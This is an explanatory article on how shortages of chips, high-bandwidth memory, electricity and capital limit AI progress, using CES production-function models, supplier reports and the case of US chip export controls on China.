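# Compute and hardware bottlenecks on AI progress, and how production and research adapt to them

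## What does it mean for an input to limit the pace of AI progress?

Building better artificial intelligence (AI) models takes specialised chips, memory to feed those chips, electricity, training data, and researchers to decide what to try next. Some of these inputs are in short supply, and forecasters disagree about the consequences. Some expect the scarcest input to hold back everything else. Others expect developers to adapt to the shortage with cheaper experiments, better algorithms or a different mix of equipment. Both sides use the word "bottleneck", but they often mean different things by it.

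### What goes into a better model

Compute is computing work or capacity, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Developers use it in three ways. Training compute is used for the final run that produces a released model, during which the hardware adjusts the model's internal numbers using a very large body of data. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test an idea, such as a new architecture or a different mix of data, and don't produce a product. Inference compute is used to run a model after its training, for customers or for the developer's own research.

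*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) connects these inputs in a model of how AI systems might speed up AI research. Researchers, experimental compute and inference compute produce better algorithms. Algorithms, training compute and data produce capabilities, and more capable systems then help with the next round of research. A shortage can therefore slow progress at different stages. Too little data would limit the model that a training run produces, while too little experimental compute would slow the search for better training methods.

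Better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles if a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with ten times the chips and three times the efficiency has thirty times the effective compute, and a developer whose stock of chips has stopped growing can still increase its effective compute by improving its algorithms.

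That multiplication assumes that an algorithmic gain is worth the same factor at every scale. In this simple model, capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so a hundredfold rise in either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, where min means the smaller of the two. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because the hardware is too small to exploit the better algorithm. If T also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. They think the simple product is wrong as a description of progress so far, because algorithmic gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones. Effective compute still works as a common unit for algorithmic and hardware gains, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if training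 compute stopped growing.

Research labour can also no longer be measured just by counting employees. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. If one copy takes c units of compute to run, a company can run A × K_inf / c copies, where K_inf is its inference compute and A is again the efficiency of its algorithms. Total research labour is the human staff plus these copies, so more efficient algorithms add researchers without requiring more chips. This makes it useful to ask what happens when labour grows enormously and hardware does not, even though no human workforce could grow that way.

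### Expensive, short, or binding

People often conflate three claims about an input: that it is expensive, that its supply grows more slowly than buyers want, and that it sets the rate of progress. Any of them can be true without the others.

The amount developers spend on an input gives some information about how much it limits progress. If a developer picks the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, and doubling every input would double research effort, then each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in effort from 1% more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to estimate the importance of inputs from research budgets. For example, a company that spends 60% of its research budget on compute would get about 0.6% more research effort from 1% more compute. But the result holds only near the current mix, so it can't be used to estimate what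 a hundred times as many researchers could do with the same chips.

An input can limit production even when it accounts for a small share of costs. In 2022 German industry faced the loss of Russian natural gas, which made up a small part of the cost of national production. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) point out in *The Power of Substitution* that if each unit of output required a fixed amount of gas, with no substitute, a 20% cut in gas would cut output by 20%, however little the gas cost.

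A shortage is a gap between what buyers want and what suppliers deliver, and it can open even while supply grows very fast. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The compute in notable training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the rates for chips and training runs both continued, the largest runs would take an ever larger share of all chips, and some buyers would not get the chips they wanted. The effect on progress depends on how well those buyers can substitute other inputs for chips. They may hire more engineers and lose little, or they may find that the engineers lack the compute to run experiments.

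An input is a bottleneck, or binding constraint, in the strict sense when adding more of the other inputs barely increases the rate of progress. Prices and waiting lists can't establish this, because it is a claim about what would happen if the other inputs increased. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their own research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, or with twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers achieved almost nothing and doubling both inputs doubled progress, compute would be binding. Answers in between require a way to describe how far one input can substitute for the other.

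### Complements, substitutes and the ceiling

Economists describe the link between inputs and output with a production function. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies one to AI by treating compute as capital, since computers are durable goods that help to produce something else, and researchers as labour. Hence the customary letters K and L. The usual choice for studying bottlenecks is the CES production function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution:

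Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, here the pace of improvement in AI software. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ).

If researchers' wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, the elasticity σ is about 0.5; if they use 20% more, it is about 2. When σ is below 1 (ρ negative), the inputs are complements, and a plentiful supply of one makes the other more valuable. When σ is above 1 (ρ positive), they are substitutes, and a developer with enough of one could do without the other entirely. AI research could plausibly fall on either side. As Whitfill and Wu explain, researchers can put more thought into choosing and designing experiments so that they need fewer,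 but eventually someone has to test an idea in a run that uses a lot of compute. Their two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1.

For complements the formula implies a hard limit. Fix K at 1 and let L grow. Output is then

Y = [α + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ negative, L^ρ is one divided by a growing number, so the labour term shrinks towards zero. This leaves only α in the bracket, and output approaches α^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to AI research with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or 32. (A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone.) With today's chips, even unlimited researchers of unlimited skill would improve AI software at most 32 times as fast as it improves now.

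Output approaches that ceiling slowly. Ten times the labour gives about 2.8 times the output, and 1,000 times the labour gives about 10 times the output. The table compares this case with others that have the same α, with compute fixed throughout.

| ρ | σ | Output with 2× labour | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
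| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The bottom row is the Cobb-Douglas function, the borderline case between complements and substitutes. The formula above would divide by zero at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches Y = K^α L^(1−α). With α = 0.5 and K = 1, output is the square root of labour, so 1,000 times the labour gives about 32 times the output. This matches the ceiling in the row above only by coincidence. Returns to labour still diminish, but output has no ceiling.

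In the column for doubled labour, the values for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 differ by about one per cent, far less than the error in any measurement of research output. At a million times the labour, they differ by a factor of more than forty. Ordinary variation in staffing can therefore hardly reveal which row describes AI research, and the answer matters most in conditions that no company has yet experienced.

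The formula also allows an input to become limiting gradually. With ρ = −0.2 and equal amounts of both inputs, 1% more compute adds 0.5% to output. After a thousandfold rise in labour, it adds about 0.8%, while another 1% of labour adds only 0.2%. Near the ceiling, output rises in proportion to compute. A ceiling on the pace of progress does not limit how capable AI can become. The ceiling in this example is thirty-two times today's pace, which would be extraordinarily fast, so someone who believes compute will eventually bind can still expect upheaval first. However, Whitfill and Wu add a term for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve, and if that effect is strong, progress slows even when research effort is at its maximum.

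K can be measured as raw compute, which stays constant if the stock of chips does. Whitfill and Wu also try a version in which K is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trial runs whose size is a sizeable fraction of the largest current training runs. As the largest models grow, each such experiment uses more compute, so the same chips can run fewer of them. Better algorithms do not help, since they stretch experimental and training compute by the same factor. If the largest training runs grow faster than a laboratory's stock of chips, the laboratory could add chips every year and still be able to run fewer near-frontier experiments.

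### When methods change

σ, treated so far as a constant, depends in practice on how long people have to adjust. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, observes that a production technique suits a particular mix of inputs. If a factory doubles its workers but keeps the same machines, the old technique makes poor use of the extra workers, which is why measured elasticities tend to be below 1. Given time, somebody may invent a technique that suits the new mix. The short-run elasticity therefore depends on the technique in use, and the long-run elasticity depends on how easily people can find other techniques. Jones shows that if the quality of possible techniques follows a Pareto distribution, in which very good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so, the long-run function is Cobb-Douglas and the ceiling disappears. This result depends on the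 assumed distribution, and nobody knows whether ideas for AI research follow it.

A second reason for the gap is that equipment is what economists call putty-clay. Before a firm builds a machine, it can choose almost any ratio of capital to labour. Once the machine is built, that ratio is fixed, and the firm can change its overall mix only as it replaces old machines with new ones. Data centres seem a fair example, since their owners largely settle the balance of processors, memory and power before construction.

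American energy use shows how wide the gap between short-run and long-run substitution can be. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) examines US fossil energy from 1949 onwards and finds that energy's share of output rose and fell almost exactly with its price. If firms had been able to switch away quickly, they would have bought less when prices jumped, and the share would have moved much less. The paper therefore concludes that the short-run elasticity is close to zero. Yet after the oil shocks of the 1970s, energy-saving technical change took off after decades of dormancy. The paper projects that energy's share will settle a little below 10% of output, whereas without such innovation it would climb towards 100%. However, it infers the technical change from prices and quantities through a CES function rather than observing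 it directly. Technical progress that saved capital and labour also tended to slow when energy-saving progress sped up.

Production adaptation, which closes this gap, means changing methods, designs or the mix of inputs so that a scarce input matters less. It moves a company to a lower row of the table, whereas hiring more researchers to work in the old way moves the company along the same row.

Even a little substitution can sometimes prevent most of the output loss from a shortage. In the German gas example, Moll and colleagues calculate that raising σ from 0 to just 0.05 reduces the loss from 20% to 2.7%. That figure doesn't carry over to AI, because it depends on gas being a small share of production. With σ at 0.05, the CES formula reproduces the 2.7% loss when the scarce input has a weight of 0.01, but gives a 17% loss when the weight is 0.5, as in the table. Developers need much better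 substitutes when the scarce input is a large share of production.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithmic gains in AI may have favoured large training runs because developers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. Developers who expected a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods, but it is hard to predict how quickly they would find any. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, whereas human economies have taken years or decades to reorganise, but nobody has observed such a rapid reorganisation.

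Forecasts of the next few years need to consider whether a way around a shortage exists and whether it can be put in place fast enough to matter. At the current growth rate, the world would have about 36 times as many AI chips in three years, so by the time a three-year adjustment was finished, the shortage would be different from the one that prompted it.

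## Which parts of the hardware supply are short, and how do builders work around them?

An AI data centre depends on a long supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make processors for Nvidia and other designers, while SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that sits beside those processors. Other companies assemble the parts into servers, which also need a building, electricity and funding. In October 2026 TSMC and SK hynix told investors that demand already exceeded what they could supply, and ASML expected the same for its machines in 2027.

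### From lithography to servers

Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto wafers, the thin silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. The most advanced processors need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes them, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML sold 17 EUV systems for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of about €240 million each, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

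ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects the company's planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, as RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports. ASML had already promised 30% more capacity for 2028 and is looking for ways to add more. But customers wait more than a year for delivery, and the first phase of ASML's second Dutch site won't be complete until 2029, according to cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an*. In the meantime, ASML sells upgrades that let installed lithography machines process more wafers. Strong demand for these upgrades helped push third-quarter service revenue about €400 million above forecast. Upgrades are the fastest remedy for a lithography shortage, though they only help chipmakers that already own the machines.

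TSMC is nearly as hard to replace. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, as saying every leading AI chip passes through TSMC's factories. In October, TSMC's managers said demand for AI chips still far exceeded what they could supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

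TSMC is building quickly. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October call with investors, counts nearly 25 construction projects. One is an additional factory in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, which TSMC expects to enter volume production in the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months after the announcement. In Arizona, TSMC has finished the building for its second factory and is installing equipment. Production there won't start until the third quarter of 2027, which is earlier than originally planned but still most of a year after the call.

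TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, which leaves at least $19 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third. TSMC has a reason not to spend faster, because a factory that opens during a slump loses money for years. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was being prudent in its planning for 2027, given weakness in consumer markets. Chip designers could switch to Samsung or Intel, but they would have to redesign their chips for a different manufacturing process. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use Terafab, a chip factory Elon Musk plans to build, on the condition that TSMC operates it.

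The next stage, advanced packaging, mounts processors and memory side by side on a shared base with very dense wiring between them. The area a lithography machine can expose at one time, called a reticle field, limits the size of a single chip. Packaging gets round this by joining several chips so closely that they behave almost as one. TSMC already sells packages with five times the area of a reticle field and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times the area. Larger packages increase the computing power of each unit without finer circuits, but each one takes up more packaging capacity, and a defect can waste everything mounted on it. TSMC plans 13 new plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging over the next few years, with five or six more abroad. Packaging lines need less specialized equipment than wafer factories, so manufacturers can usually add them sooner.

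Servers are the easiest part of the chain to speed up. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install newly delivered hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.)

### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, typically eight or twelve, that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The chips are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and laptops. To produce text, the processor must read a language model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory over and over. If the memory is slow, the expensive processor sits idle much of the time.

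A factory that switches from ordinary DRAM to HBM gives up roughly three bits of ordinary memory for every bit of HBM it makes. One reason is that an HBM chip holds fewer bits than an ordinary chip of the same area, because it needs space for a very wide interface and thousands of vertical connections through the silicon. Stacking also wastes some good chips, because a single faulty layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack had a 98% chance of bonding correctly, only 78% of stacks would work.

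Suppose a company makes 300 units of ordinary memory from 100 wafers, then moves 20 of those wafers to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It gains 20 units of HBM but loses 60 units of ordinary memory, so its total output of bits falls by 13% even though it processes as many wafers as before. A boom in demand for AI memory can therefore cause a shortage of all memory.

SK hynix has nearly half of the HBM market, according to figures from the bank Nomura in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). In its third-quarter results, SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030 because leading-edge production is difficult and new plants take a long time to build. Its revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, and its operating margin reached 80%. Long-term agreements with 14 customers cover more than half of its total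 production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026).

These statements come from SK hynix, which benefits when buyers fear a shortage. The "sold out" volumes include orders still under negotiation. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the call, reports that the company also said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. In a shortage, buyers often ask several suppliers for the same parts, which inflates such figures. SK hynix says it checks its customers' finances and the readiness of their other suppliers before it counts their demand. Prices are better evidence than stated demand. Between the second and third quarters, SK hynix's average DRAM price rose by more than 25%, while its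 shipments grew by only about 10%.

New plants will add memory supply slowly. SK hynix expects its M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site to be fully operating in 2027. Another plant, costing $13 billion, won't start until 2030, according to Root.cz (2026). SK hynix's managers warned that more factories won't increase memory output proportionally, because HBM takes more processing per bit and finer circuits no longer add as many bits as they used to.

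The fastest way to make more HBM is to shift capacity from ordinary memory, and consumers bear much of the cost. Root.cz expects memory for computers, phones and games consoles to become scarcer and more expensive. The Korean broker Eugene Investment & Securities forecasts that average DRAM prices will rise a further 17% in the first quarter of 2027, as increases for products such as smartphone memory take full effect.

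AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory for a while, but eventually their supply can grow only as fast as total output does. According to 董's account, SK hynix expects the demand that DRAM suppliers can meet to grow by about 25% in 2027. If, for illustration, AI data centres bought 30% of the world's DRAM and doubled their purchases every year while total output grew by 25% a year, their share would reach 48% after one year and 77% after two. In the third year they would need more memory than the whole industry makes. This limit had not yet shown up in early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of AI chips grew 4.1-fold a year, faster than their arithmetic capacity.

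Another workaround is to put less memory in each stack. According to press reports, Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4, the current generation, and will accept some stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. A manufacturer can then turn 24 memory chips into three stacks instead of two, and so equip more processors. Shorter stacks also fail less often. At the same 98% success rate per layer, 85% of them would work. But each stack holds a third less, so a large model has to be spread over more processors. SK hynix told investors that the next version, HBM4E, will offset much of this loss because each of its chips holds more.

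Buyers can also commit earlier. SK hynix's agreements typically run for five years, and customers pay deposits and accept prices that follow the market within an agreed range. The number of customers with such agreements rose from 10 to 14 in one quarter, and Korean media report that some Chinese technology companies want contracts lasting until 2035. Prepaid contracts determine who gets the existing supply and give the manufacturer more confidence to build, but they don't increase memory production in the short run. The buyer risks not needing what it has ordered.

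Memory shortages have a long history of turning into gluts, and in autumn 2026 many investors feared another. Memory shares fell sharply before SK hynix published its results. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of future overcapacity. The risk arises because manufacturers that order equipment during the same shortage tend to open their new plants at about the same time. ASML expects its sales of equipment for memory to rise by about 75% in 2026, so a lot of new capacity is on the way. Demand depends heavily on a few very large companies. Wong told the news agency AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel any slowdown in those companies' spending, and SK hynix's finance chief conceded that these buyers had begun to examine returns more closely.

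The evidence for a shortage in 2027 is strong because buyers have signed contracts, prices are rising, and manufacturers can't finish new plants any sooner. The evidence for a shortage in 2030 is much weaker, because contracts cover only part of the output even for 2028, and the plants that manufacturers are starting now will be in production by 2030.

### Electricity

Nvidia's H100 processor, which has become the usual unit for counting AI compute, draws up to 700 watts, according to Epoch AI. The newer B300 draws 1,400 watts and does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so it is only about a quarter more efficient. Cooling and other equipment also use power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 1.1 kilowatts each. Worldwide, AI compute draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New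 York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Before a data centre of this size can connect to the grid, the operator has to study whether its lines and power stations can carry the load, and it may require new substations or transmission lines. Applicants wait in a queue, which grows longer when developers apply in several places before they choose one. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Where a grid connection takes longer than that, it determines when the site can open.

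Builders avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, usually with gas. xAI ran gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre in Memphis while it waited for a larger grid supply. Small turbines generally burn more fuel per unit of electricity than large modern power stations. They also pollute the air nearby, so they need permits and can provoke local opposition. If many builders choose gas at the same time, they may have to wait for turbines instead of grid connections.

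Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, so no single site has to supply all the power. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre in 2023. However, processors working on the same model must keep exchanging updates, and links between cities are much slower than the cables inside a building. Engineers can have the processors exchange updates less often, but that complicates training and may make it less efficient.

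So far the largest sites have kept growing. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record computing capacity every seven months. As of November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, now xAI's parent company. Earlier in the year xAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100 equivalents there. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had about 500,000 at the end of 2025.

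The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects processor and memory manufacturing to hold the industry back more than electricity, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an unofficial summary of his views. He thinks the United States can add about 20 gigawatts of power a year with gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades.

A rough calculation supports Patel for 2026 but not for long after. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's 1.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 18 gigawatts. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year while its power use has tripled, so its compute per watt has improved by about a third each year. If the world's compute keeps tripling and efficiency improves at that rate, power demand will grow 2.25-fold a year, to about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 90 a year later.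 The increase would be roughly 22 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and over 110 in 2028. Patel's 20 gigawatts a year would cover nearly all of the 2026 increase but less than a fifth of the 2028 increase. Other countries will build some of the capacity, but to meet this demand they would have to build most of it from 2027.

Power contracts are growing at about the necessary rate for now. SK hynix's finance chief said that the capacity secured by large cloud companies would more than double in 2027. But signing a contract for power is easier than delivering it on time.

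### Money

The Information argues that capital has overtaken compute as the main bottleneck. It reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has put the cost of one gigawatt of capacity at up to $50 billion. Its argument draws on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy chips to rent them out and so are affected more by the cost of finance than Google or Microsoft would be.

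Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes instead, from the case of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading companies. Anthropic's infrastructure plans far exceed its own resources, but it can get other companies to cover much of the cost. Park describes one such arrangement, a $15 billion financing package for a data centre in Hubbard, Texas. These arrangements let a developer expand within months of finding a partner, but they also create obligations that it must meet even if its sales disappoint.

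The two positions are easier to reconcile when considered year by year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At Huang's estimated cost per gigawatt, that pays for about 20 gigawatts, close to the 22 needed to triple compute again. The 50 gigawatts needed in 2027 would cost $2.5 trillion. SK hynix expects capital spending by large cloud companies to grow by more than 60% in 2027. If spending across the industry grew at the same rate, it would reach about $1.6 trillion, enough for 32 gigawatts. Huang's figure is an upper estimate, so the gap may be smaller, but it suggests that a shortage of money will slow the growth of compute as early as 2027, even if every builder finds enough electricity.

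The largest companies are close to being unable to pay for expansion out of current income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they must borrow, issue shares or draw on savings. They can do so for years if investors expect good returns, so continued expansion depends more on that confidence than on how much cash any one company holds.

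### Getting more from the chips that exist

AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips can use rival chips, mainly Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia supplies just over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon added about 575,000 Trainium2 chips in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 390,000 H100s. It also estimates that the B300 costs about $17,000 per H100 equivalent, while the TPU v7 and Trainium2 cost between $5,000 and $6,000. Customers won't see the whole difference, because part of it comes from Google and Amazon designing their own chips and not paying Nvidia's profit margin. H100 equivalents also measure peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a particular model.

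Moving to another type of chip takes months of software work, since engineers have to rewrite and tune the low-level code. Anthropic has done this and runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. In April 2026 it signed further deals with Google and Amazon, and Amazon aims to bring a gigawatt of Trainium capacity online during the year. Rival chips free a developer from depending on Nvidia, but they do little to relieve a shortage of wafers or memory, because TSMC manufactures them too and they also need HBM.

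A company that needs capacity quickly can rent it from a competitor. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. Renting moves existing chips to the company that values them most, but doesn't add to the world's supply.

Rationing works even faster because it frees inference compute immediately, but it worsens the service and may drive customers away. Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand in spring 2026, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Other methods are less visible. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to models that answer quickly, and Anthropic began offering a smaller model by default, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute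 crunch*.

Builders can get more out of each chip by using lower-precision arithmetic. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 means more rounding, but it halves the memory and data traffic, and modern AI chips can perform about twice as many operations per second. Too much rounding makes training unstable or answers less accurate, so engineers keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts compute by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations, so its count already includes the speedup that a developer still training in 16 bits could gain by switching.

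The table sorts the main workarounds by speed. The timings are approximate, because suppliers and developers don't publish them on a common basis.

| Workaround | What it relieves | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits, smaller default models | Inference compute | Days | Worse service |
| Renting a rival's data centre | Chips and power | Weeks to months | High rent; the rival loses the capacity |
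| Lower-precision arithmetic | Chips and memory | Months | Engineering work, possible errors |
| Shorter HBM stacks | Memory | Months | Less memory per processor |
| Switching lines to HBM | HBM | Months to a year | Dearer consumer electronics |
| TPUs and Trainium | Nvidia's chips | Months to over a year | New software; same wafers and memory |
| Training across several sites | Power at one site | Months to over a year | Slower communication |
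| On-site gas generation | Grid connection | Months to years | Dearer power, air pollution |
| New wafer or memory factories | Chips and memory | About two to four years | Tens of billions of dollars, risk of a glut |

Most of the quick measures either take capacity from another user or get more out of existing capacity, and a company can use each of them only a limited number of times. Lasting growth in supply depends mainly on slower measures, such as building new factories, which manufacturers must start years before they know how large demand will be.

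### Has the supply of compute slowed?

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If these shortages already held back AI hardware as a whole, we would expect slower growth. Epoch AI estimates each quarter's chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, converts them into H100 equivalents, and fits an exponential trend. It counts about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation.

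The figures stop in late 2025, before the shortages of autumn 2026. Growth slowed slightly in 2025, the last full year, when 2.7 times as much new compute was installed as in 2024. That is at the lower edge of the confidence interval, and one year could easily differ from the trend by chance.

Epoch AI expected the stock of AI compute to grow about threefold again in 2026, but two of its own figures imply that it would grow about 2.5-fold. Capital spending by the large cloud companies was growing about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 2026 would add about 2.2 times as much new compute as 2025. If the stock tripled from about 7 million to 20 million H100 equivalents in 2025, then 13 million were new. Adding another 29 million in 2026 would bring the total to 49 million.

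Higher memory prices could further reduce the compute that extra spending buys, since some of the money goes to paying more for the same parts. SK hynix's quarterly revenue rose by about 80 trillion won (roughly $60 billion) in a year, while total AI capital spending is about $250 billion a quarter. Not all of SK hynix's sales go to AI, and some of the increase reflects larger volumes, but memory prices have now risen enough to affect how much compute a given budget buys.

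Rental prices show that demand has outrun supply. The hourly price of renting an AI processor rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, whereas rents normally fall as chips age and better ones arrive. The increase doesn't show that supply slowed, because a surge in demand would have the same effect. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter of 2026, faster than any chip factory can expand.

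TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, rose 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, revenue would more than double in a year, and any improvement in the chips would add to the growth in computing power. Supply is clearly still growing very fast, though probably less than 3.3-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the stock would be about 16 times as large after three years, compared with 36 times at 3.3-fold.

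The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's stock grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry can build. For the companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

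## What did Chinese developers achieve with restricted access to chips?

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese developers kept their engineers and money, so the controls are the closest thing to an experiment on how AI research adapts to scarce compute. The experiment is imperfect because the rules changed almost every year, companies found ways around them, and nobody can observe what the same developers would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

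### What the rules blocked

The first rule covered both AI chips and the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence only if it combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China. It matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, but its links to other chips in the same machine ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, closed this loophole with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then offered the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic but has plenty of memory. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2024).

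Washington later loosened the controls. In late 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese buyers in return for 25% of the revenue, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* recounts. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If all the approved chips had shipped, they would have equalled roughly 5% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

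Far fewer H200s reached China than had been approved. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even licensed ones. Legal H200 sales therefore can't have contributed much to the Chinese models of 2026.

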